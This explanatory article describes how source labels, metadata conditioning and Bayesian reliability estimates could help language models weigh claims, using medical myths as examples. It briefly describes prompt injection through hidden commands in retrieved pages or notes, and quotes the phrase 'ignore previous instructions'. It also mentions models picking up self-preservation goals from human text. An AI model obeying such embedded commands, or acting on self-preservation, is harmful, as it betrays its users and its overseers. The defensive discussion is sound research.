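# Source labels and source trust in AI systems: how models could learn whom to believe

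## Why language models need to know where a claim comes from

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large collection of existing text, much of it from the web, and most of that text doesn't show who wrote it or how often the writer is right. Source labelling is an attempt to supply this information. Related methods estimate how far to rely on a source and revise the estimate as evidence comes in. Both address an old problem in philosophy, the problem of testimony. People take most of what they know on someone else's word, so they need a way to decide whom to believe. Psychologists call the human ability to do this "epistemic vigilance".

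Suppose an anonymous poster on a parenting forum writes that vaccines cause autism, and a clinical guideline states that they do not. A web crawler copies both pages, and software strips out the layout and adds both texts to the same training collection. The guideline then has no special standing. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that people adjust for the source of what they read, while language models "process all content as equivalent samples". In their example, a joke about Apple's chief executive ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") counts as much as a biography.

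Disputed or debunked medical claims appear in real training data. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) compiled twelve pairs of terms that such claims link, including vaccines and autism, and Covid and 5G. They searched large public training collections for these pairs and found that a non-negligible portion of the documents supported the claims. They also found that some models repeated the claims.

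### What next-word training rewards

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the penalty slightly smaller. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts.

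Suppose a hundred documents contain the words "vaccines and autism are", followed by "linked" in 30 of them and "unrelated" in 70. If the model gives "linked" the probability *p*, its average penalty is −0.3 log *p* − 0.7 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.3, the share of documents claiming a link. The calculation doesn't depend on whether vaccines cause autism. If a campaign tripled the number of false documents, the value of *p* that minimizes the penalty would rise to 0.56.

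A model might still come to favor correct answers, because they follow from common rules while many errors are haphazard, which could make the correct ones easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters reached 59.0%, and three smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When a single false rule generated all the errors for a type of problem, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size (below 50%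 because the false solutions were slightly shorter). Models of up to 3 billion parameters went from 5 points above the neutral mark to 7 below it once they could learn which error to expect.

One false rule, built differently, did lose ground to the truth, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for it. The experiments also used small models doing algebra. Still, a medical myth looks more like the consistent rule than the random error, since the people who repeat it tend to tell the same story. Training on more text of the same kind would not obviously remove it.

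### Inferring the source from style

The same training objective does reward a model for working out who is writing, because text is easier to predict when the speaker is known. "Vaccines cause" continues differently in a health agency's bulletin than on a conspiracy site. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate the personas in their data, where a persona is the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. In the synthetic text of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), statements come in pairs whose endings are either both correct or both random. A model that detects an error in the first statement should therefore assign a lower probability to the correct ending of the second.

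Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful writers share enough features for a model to group them together. They found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, could predict better than chance from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful. They then fine-tuned the model on truthful answers to one set of questions. Its rate of truthful answers on 164 unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Since the training questions held no facts that would help with the test questions, fine-tuning must have changed something more general. That may not have been a representation of truth, because many of the test questions rest on a false premise and "no" is often the right reply,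 as Joshi and colleagues note.

Style is one feature a model could group writers by. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with conflicting biographies of a thousand invented people, written in different styles. After fine-tuning on both versions, the model LLaMA-2-7B gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style one in 63.9% of comparisons, and a higher probability than the social-media version in 60.7%. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%, and showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. Li and colleagues attribute these preferences to models learning to favour features of text that agrees with the rest of the data. This is useful when most of the data is right, but it leads models to favour errors when most of the data is wrong.

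Style is also easy to copy. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, inserted single false recommendations into real hospital discharge notes and gave them to language models. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it, according to Mount Sinai's February 2026 press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, overall, the models accepted false claims in 46.1% of cases in clinical notes and in 8.9% when the text came from the forum site Reddit. This gap may not be due to style alone, because the researchers made up the clinical claims, while the Reddit items were common myths that probably appeared in the training data together with their refutations. Stronger evidence is that the models were more likely to accept a claim when the researchers added a sentence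 in which a senior clinician vouched for it. The models, including GPT-4o, are older than today's, but the weakness follows from how they learned. Without a source label, a model treats text that reads like a doctor's note as evidence that a doctor wrote it.

### Where trust can act

Source information can make a difference at three points. One is training, where it affects what the model learns. Gao and colleagues, for instance, put each document's web address before its text so that the model could connect the content with its origin.

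Source trust also matters in retrieval, where it determines which documents reach the model. Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents when a user asks a question and the model answers from them. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, advised users to put glue on pizza. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, attribute this to joke Reddit posts that the underlying model treated as serious. A stricter search component could have left those posts out.

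The model could also have read the posts and disregarded them, so the remaining point is how much an answer changes when a source contradicts it. Ahdritz and Kleiman built test cases for this around invented institutions. In one, an encyclopedia-style article gives a government institute's annual budget as \$11 billion, and a piece of fan fiction gives it as \$9.5 billion. A careful reader would answer \$11 billion. When asked, their models could identify which kinds of source were better, but they still repeated material from the worst ones.

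So progress at one point does not automatically carry over to the others. Restricting retrieval to approved guidelines does not change what a hospital's model learned from forums during pretraining. A model that has learned the right facts may still abandon them when it reads a confidently worded web page that contradicts them.

### Reliability, trust and what they leave out

A source here is the person, outlet, website, database, instrument or other AI system that a claim comes from. A source label is information about origin or reliability attached to a document or claim, such as a web address, a quality score, or a rewording of the claim as "S asserted X". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this last form. It calls the record that someone said something a communication act, which can be true even when the claim inside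 it is false. For example, the statement "A forum user wrote that vaccines cause autism" is true, so a model can learn it without learning anything false.

A source's reliability is the probability that what it reports is true, for a given kind of claim. A parenting forum, for example, may be reliable about teething but not about rare diseases. Trust is the reliability that a person or a system assigns to the source, and it can be too high or too low. A reliability score is a number that represents a source's reliability. Human raters may supply the score or a program may compute it, and it can be wrong even when everyone trusts it.

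A source's reliability is separate from its authority to give instructions. A drug database may be right nearly always about interactions, but a hospital's AI assistant should not forward patient records because of an instruction in the database. The doctor using the assistant may give it orders and still be wrong about the drug. A model that confuses reliability with authority is vulnerable to an attack that *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes, in which someone hides commands in a web page or a clinical note and a model that retrieves the text follows them.

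In the Mount Sinai study, adding a remark that many people supported a false statement made the models less likely to accept it, by almost 20 percentage points on average. Popularity in the training data works differently, because it is not stated and it raises the probability that a model assigns to the claim's wording.

A source's reliability also does not establish whether a single claim is true. *Improving medical experts' efficiency of misinformation detection* points out that labels for whole websites are insufficient, since articles from credible sources can contain false claims and articles from poor sources can contain true ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman add that an outlet whose stated facts are consistently accurate may still be selective in what it covers, so a high reliability score does not rule out omissions.

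### One report from a source of known reliability

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which a report should change a probability. Let *H* be the claim that two drugs interact, and let *P*(*H*) be its prior, the probability before the report. Suppose that a source answers such yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *r*, whichever answer is right. If it reports an interaction, the posterior, or probability after the report, is

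$$P(H \mid \text{report}) = \frac{r\,P(H)}{r\,P(H) + (1-r)\,(1-P(H))}.$$

With a prior of 0.3 and a source of reliability 0.9, the posterior is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. This is lower than 0.9 because interactions were unlikely to start with, so a larger share of the reported interactions are mistakes. With *r* = 0.55, only slightly better than chance, the posterior is 0.34. At *r* = 0.5 it stays at 0.3. At *r* = 0.2 it drops to about 0.10, because the source is wrong more often than right and its "yes" is therefore evidence for "no".

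The rule also shows where popularity fails as a substitute. Ten forum posters with *r* = 0.55 who reached their views independently would together raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.76, nearly as far as the one good source. Ten posters who copied an eleventh would raise it only to 0.34. A model could distinguish these cases using a record of who copied what from whom, but not from a count of documents.

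A high rate of correct answers can mislead too. If 90% of home remedies are harmless, a website that calls all of them harmless is right 90% of the time, but its verdict on any particular remedy carries no information, because it would say the same about a harmful one. The formula above excludes this case by requiring the same *r* for both answers. It also assumes that *r* is known, but in practice a system usually has to estimate the source's reliability and the claim's truth together.

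### Labelling compared with deleting

Developers already deal with bad text, mostly by removing it. The main collection that Gao and colleagues used, for example, contained only documents that a program had rated as high quality. If unreliable sources do harm, deleting them may seem simpler than labeling them.

Online forums would be among the first sources a strict filter removed, and much useful advice would be lost with them. Farrell (2018), in *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, checked six months of parents' advice on two forums against medical reference works. The evidence at least partly supported 54.1% of the advice on one forum and 47.2% on the other, and at least partly refuted 16.2% and 6.3%, respectively. Farrell found no evidence either way for much of the rest. Deleting these forums would remove between three and eight pieces of supported advice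 for every refuted piece. These ratios are rough because a single librarian coded the advice, without a physician.

In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) had eight doctors and nine lay people rate 25 threads from Reddit, Mumsnet and Patient. Of 78 complete assessments, 25 fell in the best of four score bands and three in the worst. Quality varied by subject. Of the 20 lowest ratings, 17 went to threads about chickenpox and only one to a thread about diabetes. A topic-specific label can reflect that difference, unlike a filter that keeps or drops whole sites. Filters can also remove content unintentionally. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that cleaning C4, a widely used training collection, had disproportionately excluded certain clusters of content, some of them about health.

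Deleting false claims from the training data also removes knowledge of what people falsely believe. A parent who asks a model how vaccines cause autism has a particular story in mind, and a useful reply has to recognise it, say where it came from and explain what is wrong with it. A model trained without the claim would struggle to do this, and could not predict what a worried reader is likely to have heard. Labelling the forum post with its source keeps it in the data as evidence of what someone said.

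There is still a case for deleting misinformation instead of labelling it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites a study in which small amounts of medical misinformation in the training data increased a model's harmful outputs while its scores on common benchmarks stayed good. If misinformation is kept but labelled wrongly, or if the model learns the content and ignores the label, the false claim does the same damage as it would without a label, and ordinary tests may fail to reveal it. A developer can delete spam and deliberate fabrication and label the rest, but labelling helps only if training teaches the model to use the labels, while deletion works regardless.

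## Putting source labels into training data

The simplest source label is a line of text at the top of a document. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a short derivation of what such a line changes. Suppose that every training document comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit. Call the source *s*, the words so far *c* and the next token *w*. A model without labels has to work out the source from the text, so its probability for the next token is an average over the two possibilities:

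$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid c)\,P(w \mid s, c).$$

The factor *P*(*s* | *c*) is the model's estimate of who is writing. A labelled model doesn't need it, because the label supplies *s*.

Suppose "linked" follows "vaccines and autism are" with probability 0.6 on a parenting forum and 0.02 in a health agency's bulletins. A model that rates the two sources equally likely gives "linked" a probability of 0.31. If the agency's name is at the top of the page, the probability drops to 0.02. A correct label also prevents a writer from shifting the estimate with a few sentences in the right style, as they could on an unlabeled page.

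### A web address before each document

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Metadata is information about a document, such as its address or date. During the first 90% of pretraining, each document begins with a line naming its site, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text. This label omits the rest of the address. Training does not penalize the model for failing to predict the label, because preliminary runs that counted those tokens gave slightly worse results.

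The last 10% of training, the cooldown, uses ordinary documents with no address. People rarely type a web address before asking a model a question, and a model trained only on documents with addresses does badly without them. When Gao and colleagues left out the cooldown, the average score on ten standard tests was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the score fell from 42.7 to 28.8. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7. Spreading the unlabelled 10% evenly through training gave 56.4, so the order matters much less than including some unlabelled text.

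Those scores come from a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model of the same size needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so adding the addresses cut the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues also trained models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and tried two other web collections. MeCo scored higher each time, though the gain was smaller for the smallest model. The team ran each experiment only once, and the benefit varied between tests. The score on OpenBookQA, another science test, rose by 5.2 points, while scores on three tests of commonsense, physical and social reasoning fell by 0.9 to 1.6 points. The finished model was also no better than the ordinary one at predicting unseen text.

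A user can still put a web address in front of a question, and the choice of address affects how well the model answers. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses can also help. Gao and colleagues made up addresses to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com, and these raised the average score across ten tests by half a point. The same addresses made almost no difference to the scores of a model trained without labels.

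Used this way, the label is a request for a certain kind of writing. Because it is in the prompt, anyone who writes the prompt can also change the label. *Steerable by Design* avoids this weakness by feeding its conditioning signals through a separate component, which the text cannot overwrite.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model that has since been trained with labels of this kind and uses 11 billion parameters at a time. Each training text begins with a label giving its type (code, book, paper or web page), language, subject area and source. Here the model at first had to predict the label as well as the text. In a later stage, its predictions of the label no longer counted in training, on the hypothesis that it could already use the label.

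### What the label contributes

Gao and colleagues tested whether addresses help because they name sources whose quality the model has learned. They replaced each site's name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the average score was again 56.7. Evidently it was enough for the labels to show which documents belonged together, even without a recognizable name such as "wikipedia". Labels that kept only the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less, presumably because the groups were too large. Labeling each document with a two- or three-word topic, generated from its text by another language model, scored 56.6, so grouping by subject worked about as well as grouping by source.

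A random string contains no information about reliability, but the model might still learn which strings come before text that agrees with the rest of the data. Gao and colleagues leave two explanations open, and counting the tokens saved can't distinguish between them. Training with labels may lead the model to prioritise useful sources, or it may only give the model a better-organised representation of the text, with no information about the quality of each group.

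If web addresses helped because they indicate quality, explicit quality labels should help at least as much. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested this in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* by training models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, comparing full web addresses with quality scores and with labels for topic and format. On tests with five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. The quality scores and topic labels brought no speed-up. Adding a quality score to the address cancelled the benefit, lowering the average score from 47.8 with addresses alone to 46.1, below the 46.7 of ordinary training.

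They also ran MeCo but could not reproduce its gain. Their version scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, model and testing software may explain this. Since the addresses did help when 10% of the text was left unlabelled throughout training, the disagreement is more about the training recipe than about whether labels help. Still, MeCo's headline saving depends on such details, so it needs to be tested with more than one run per setting.

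Quality scores did poorly at least partly because the labels were too coarse. The scores ran from 0 to 5, but the collection contained only pages that scored 3 or more, so after rounding the label could take only three values, all meaning "fairly good". Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, instead wrote the unrounded scores as two-digit numbers, roughly from 25 to 50. With these labels, the model matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens, as it had with addresses. With finer topic labels, it took 80 billion. Using the address and the fine score together sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training.

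"Quality" in these experiments means educational value. A language model rated a sample of pages, and a simpler program learned to imitate the ratings. A clear, well-organised lesson could score highly even if it contained a false claim. The results with fine-grained scores therefore show that a model can use a graded label, which any scheme with reliability scores would require, but not what happens when the label measures accuracy.

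The same study tested the parts of web addresses separately. The opening "https://" did not help on its own, with an average of 46.6. The site name scored 47.2, the rest of the address 46.9, and the whole address 47.7. The part after the site name often summarizes the page, so the model can copy words from it when predicting the text, and some of what looks like learning about sources is therefore learning about headlines. Fan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict a document's quality from the models' internal activity. These did best on models that had trained with addresses or fine scores. The classifiers could also identify a newspaper article's author more accurately when the model had trained with addresses. Labels seem to make a model represent who is writing and how well, even when no label is present at test time.

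Addresses and scores are both awkward labels, because an address covers only one site among millions and a score reduces every virtue to one number. *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) uses three short descriptions instead. The first gives the kind of source (academic, government, media, personal blog and so on), the second gives the kind of content (such as reference, news or opinion), and the third gives how long the information is likely to stay valid, from "ephemeral" for share prices to "evergreen" for mathematics. A small language model reads each document with its address and fills in the labels.

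Li, Cai and Shen trained the finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model further on a random sample of web pages with these labels. Its average over ten tests rose from 52.4 to 53.5. Training on the same pages without labels lowered the average to 51.6, and training on the half of the pages that a quality filter rated better left it at 52.4. This is some support for labelling poor text instead of deleting it. The evidence for the source label in particular is much weaker. When they removed the kind of source and kept the other two descriptions, the average fell by only 0.05 points, to 53.43, which is too small a change to support a conclusion.

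The source of a news article clearly ought to matter, because the right answer to some questions, such as "Who is the president?", depends on which country the writer is in. *MAPLE* (2026) studied models pretrained on news labelled with its geographical origin. Including these labels in pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond adding them at question time. The web address probably carried most of the signal, since it contains country codes and identifies the outlet. Models can gain this benefit without judging which outlet is more reliable, because each country's answer is correct.

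### Why labels can hurt when the prompt is short

The formula for the unlabelled model suggests a possible drawback of source labels. A model that is given the source in a label gets no practice at estimating it from the text, which it usually has to do after training. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured this effect with artificial languages, where the hidden source is known exactly.

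Their program builds a string of symbols in five steps. At each step it expands every symbol into two or three others, using one of two sets of rules. These five binary choices represent the source and give 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Some models trained without labels, while others saw one, three or all five of the choices as labels on only half of the training strings, so that they also practiced without them. Higuchi and colleagues then gave every model the beginning of a new, unlabeled string and checked whether the model's continuation obeyed the combined rules. The table gives the share of grammatical results for beginnings of different lengths.

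| Choices shown as labels in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One of five | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three of five | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given five tokens, the models that had seen three or more labels almost always failed, while the unlabelled model succeeded four times out of five. Given 25 tokens, the labelled models did as well as the unlabelled one or slightly better. Classifiers that read the hidden choices from the models' internal activity showed the same pattern. With five tokens, they did no better than chance on the models with three or five labels, but by 50 or 100 tokens most of the gap with the unlabelled model had closed. The average error in predicting the next token did not show these differences, since it was nearly identical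 for all the models when they had no label to read.

A rough calculation shows why length matters so much. Suppose each word is 1.2 times as likely to come from a health agency as from a forum, and the two sources start out equally likely. After five words, the odds are 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 to 1, in favour of the agency. After fifty, they are about 9,100 to 1. Almost any reader can identify the source of a long text, but a short one contains only faint clues, and labels in the training data remove the need to learn to detect them.

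Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real text when they compared metadata types. Addresses raised the average by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 when it contained none. Many people ask a chatbot a single short question, so losing the benefit on short prompts matters. But a short question in English carries more information than five symbols of an artificial grammar, and the small models in Higuchi and colleagues' experiment had no cooldown, a final stretch of training on unlabelled text that may restore some of the lost skill. A system could also avoid the problem by supplying a label whenever it uses the model, which improved predictions in the artificial languages.

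### Labels after the text, and labels for citation

A label can also go at the end of a document. The joint probability of a text *x* and a source *s* factors as either *P*(*s*) *P*(*x* | *s*) or *P*(*x*) *P*(*s* | *x*). A label at the start trains the model on *P*(*x* | *s*), what a given source would write. If the model has to predict a label at the end, it also learns to estimate *P*(*s* | *x*), which source would write a given text, and labels at the start don't train this.

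In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues also tested labels placed after the text. Detailed topic labels in that position cut the data needed by about 20%, which was less than the best labels saved when placed before the text. Rounded quality scores, which had not helped before the text, helped a little after it. Two-digit scores did not help, although the model predicted them very accurately. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model devoted too much of its learning to the scores and too little to the text.

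In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained models specifically to predict sources. They wanted a model that answers a question from memory and names the training document where it learned the answer. This differs from citing a web page that a search component has just fetched. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) contrast such methods, which embed a marker in advance, with methods that infer the origin of an output afterwards. Markers give firmer attributions, but a developer has to plan for them before training.

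Khalifa and colleagues wrote 100,000 short documents that mixed facts about invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works and when Isaiah Brown was born. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the surnames in it, for example "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, training it to attach an identifier to each answer, and tested it on questions about the other half.

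The identifier's position made a large difference. With one identifier at the start or end of each document, the model could rarely cite documents from the second half, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole document, while each question concerned a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9% without identifiers. When its answer was right, its first choice of document was correct 47.3% of the time.

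The repetition increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. A cheaper variant put one identifier at the end of each document and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This variant cited sources reasonably well and harmed the model's English less, but it took longer to produce each answer. Both variants also needed several copies of every document with the sentences in a different order. Because making and training on these copies is expensive at full scale, Khalifa and colleagues suggest adding identifiers only to sources that developers already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia.

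Putting the identifier at the start, where MeCo puts addresses, also gave much worse answers than the other placements. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model had come to depend on seeing the identifier before it could recall the fact. The cooldown in MeCo deals with the same problem.

These experiments count tokens saved, test questions answered, grammatical strings or correct citations. None measures whether a model gives a claim more probability because a better source made it. A model could do well in all of these experiments and still repeat a myth from a forum as readily as advice from a guideline. To test this, an experimenter has to train a model on sources that contradict each other and see which one it follows.

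A model can cite a source correctly without judging whether it is reliable. If a model says that vaccines cause autism and correctly cites the forum thread the claim came from, a reader can see the source and discount the claim, but the model's own answer may be no more accurate.

### Recording claims as assertions

A label on a whole document is also too coarse for many texts. A newspaper article may report a measurement, quote a minister and deny a rumour, all under one label. The identifiers after each sentence in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment come closer to labelling single claims, but they show only which document a sentence belongs to, not whether the writer asserted the claim, quoted it or measured it.

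Bengio and colleagues want to build this distinction into the training data itself. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that a true-or-false statement is true, given everything in the training data, rather than imitate the next word of human text. Part of the motive is safety, because they argue that a model which learns to continue human writing may also pick up human goals, including self-preservation. This is less likely if the model treats the writing as evidence about its authors.

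Before training, a step called epistemic contextualization converts all text into two kinds of records. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven result. Everything else becomes a communication act, which names the source, the venue and the time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ says that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record attributes this claim to the Society and dates it 2025.

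The system can also use factual wording to state a hypothesis without attributing it to a speaker, and estimate its probability. When someone is recorded as asserting X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the record. Nobody directly observes whether X is true, so the system has to infer it from all the records that the truth of X would help explain.

Take X to be "vaccines cause autism", and let the first record, A, be "a user of a parenting forum wrote in March 2026 that vaccines cause autism". The system must account for the existence of the post, which has some probability whether or not X is true:

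$$P(A) = P(A \mid X)\,P(X) + P(A \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X).$$

Suppose such a post would appear with probability 0.6 if X were true and 0.4 if X were false, since worried parents write such posts either way. If the prior probability of X is 0.3, the post raises it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. If the post were equally likely in both cases, the probability would stay at 0.3, however emphatic the post was.

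The second record says that a clinical guideline stated that vaccines do not cause autism. Let the probability of that be 0.05 if X is true and 0.95 if it is false. The probability of X falls to about 0.03. The third record is factual and gives the measured rates of autism among vaccinated and unvaccinated children in a national register, which are the same. If that result has probability 0.02 under X and 0.8 otherwise, the probability of X ends up below one in a thousand. (All these figures are invented, and the calculation treats the three records as independent once X is settled. A real system would have to learn how each source behaves from the data.)

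The system can then separate the question of what a source says from the question of what is true. It should give the myth that vaccines cause autism a high probability when asked what forum users say about the subject, but a much lower one when asked whether vaccines cause autism. A next-word predictor gives one distribution over continuations, and which of these questions it answers depends on the wording of the prompt.

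In training, one part of the system, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that could account for a record, and another part, the Predictor, assigns them probabilities. When the proposed explanations account badly for the records, training adjusts the probabilities. This trains the Predictor on statements of the form "X is true" even on topics where the data contains only people's assertions. Documents that the system fetches while in use would need the same conversion before the Predictor reads them. A web page containing "ignore previous instructions" would then arrive as a record that some page contained those words, and the system would have no reason to obey them.

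### Objections to claim-level labels

Most text outside mathematics and the sciences consists of assertions, so the system might learn a lot about what people say but little about how to use the factual form on topics such as history or parenting. Bengio and colleagues reply that the compulsory variable "X is true" gives the system practice with the factual form wherever anyone makes a claim. They also expect the system to favor facts as explanations because one fact can explain many records. If a compound is toxic, for example, its toxicity explains laboratory results, warning labels and the complaints of people who swallowed it, in any language, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

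That argument is persuasive where measurements exist but much less so elsewhere, because a shared myth is also a simple explanation. "People in this community believe X" explains a thousand similar posts about as well as "X is true", and distinguishing the two requires records from outside the community. Krestnikov's small models lost their preference for correct answers once a single false rule generated all the errors. Those models trained on ordinary unlabelled text, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to doubt that simplicity alone favours the truth. Bengio and colleagues describe the idea that factual explanations dominate as an assumption to test. They suggest comparing the system's answers to the same claim in both forms, and checking that its probabilities stay stable under paraphrase and translation.

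The paper assigns the sorting of text to an automated process that treats a record as a communication act unless it is a direct measurement or a proven statement. The caution makes sense because recording a true measurement as "the laboratory reported 4.2" makes the system only a little less certain. If a false claim is recorded as a fact, however, the system conditions on it, which fixes its probability at 1, and no later evidence can lower it.

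The paper's own examples show how hard it is to separate verified facts from communication acts. It lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact but counts scientific theories that someone communicates as communication acts, though most people know about the Earth's orbit only from being told. Somebody must decide that this claim counts as a fact, and the paper says that the designers of the process may give some scientific statements that status. It says that rare errors will occur and recommends checks on the data and more cautious predictions. It also says that an attack on the sorting process itself could succeed.

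Value judgements raise a different problem, because philosophers disagree about whether "Torture is wrong" can be true or false in the way that a claim about a drug interaction can. Bengio and colleagues answer that the question doesn't have to be settled to label the records, since it is either true or false that a certain person said "torture is wrong". The same approach works for "Hello!", which asserts nothing, and "Red is the best color", which looks like a factual claim but expresses a preference. They don't promise that the system would converge on moral truth, and they limit their argument for its accuracy to claims that have a definite truth value.

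This works for storing what people said, but it leaves open what the system should do when a user asks whether torture is wrong. Under the rule that every asserted claim gets a variable "X is true", the sorting process has to decide which sentences make claims that can be true. That is easy enough for "this painting is better than that one", but not for "this treatment is worth the side effects", which mixes a medical estimate with a preference. Health advice is full of such sentences.

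The amount of computation needed for sorting is hard to estimate, but MeCo offers a rough comparison. Gao and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters write a topic of two or three words for each document. This took about 1,500 hours of processor time, nearly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Finding the speaker, date and status of every claim in the same text is harder. For a larger model, labelling would be a smaller share of the total computation, because it depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model trained on it.

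The comparison is still hypothetical, because Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but supply no finished algorithm and leave empirical validation to future work. Their Predictor would not start from an existing language model, so a full test would require pretraining a new system on converted text. They also mention a less demanding experiment, which is to fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective and compare its accuracy and safety with those of ordinary models.

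## Whether models learn to believe some labels more than others

An experimenter can test whether a label changes what a model believes by making one label accurate and another inaccurate, then checking how the model treats new claims that carry them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using labels that meant nothing to the model beforehand. The model came to rely more on new claims with the accurate label. They call this implicit meta-learning because the first round of training changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed it to.

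In their terms, a model internalises a statement when it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. A model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would send a tourist who wants to see the tower to Rome. Internalising a statement takes more than memorising it, since a model can learn to recite a sentence and still ignore it when answering.

### Two meaningless tags

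The experiment uses 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Random aliases replace most of the names. If Cleopatra's alias is "xyz", the model reads the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Separate documents, called definitions, connect aliases to names. Each definition consists of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag, here "qwerty", is a random six-character string that represents a source.

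In the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and definitions for 2,000 of these people. Half of the definitions had one tag and were always right, and the other half had another tag and were always wrong. A wrong definition might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers about "abc" described someone who lived in the United Kingdom. The definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model could learn which tag to rely on only by connecting them.

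The second stage added definitions of new people, 320 for each tag, but no questions. Treating the two tags differently brought no advantage in this stage. Yet when the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately about those whose definitions had the reliable tag. They repeated the experiment 20 times with fresh tags, aliases and groupings, and describe the difference as "small but significant". The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had learned the words of both but made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag.

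The model didn't completely ignore definitions with the unreliable tag. In the first stage, wrong definitions slightly lowered its score on held-out questions compared with no definition, even though it had seen five correct answers about each person. It had apparently learned some of the false link between alias and name just from seeing them together.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a more direct test, asking the model, "What is the name of xyz?" Accuracy was lower overall, but the gap between the two tags was wider. They can't explain one of the results. They had given some of the new definitions a third tag, which the model had never seen before, and it answered better about those than about definitions with the reliable tag. So on this test the model had learned to discount the unreliable tag, but not to favor the reliable tag over an unfamiliar one. When they trained on all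 the data in a single stage, the model did answer better about definitions with the reliable tag than about those with the new one.

### When the effect appears

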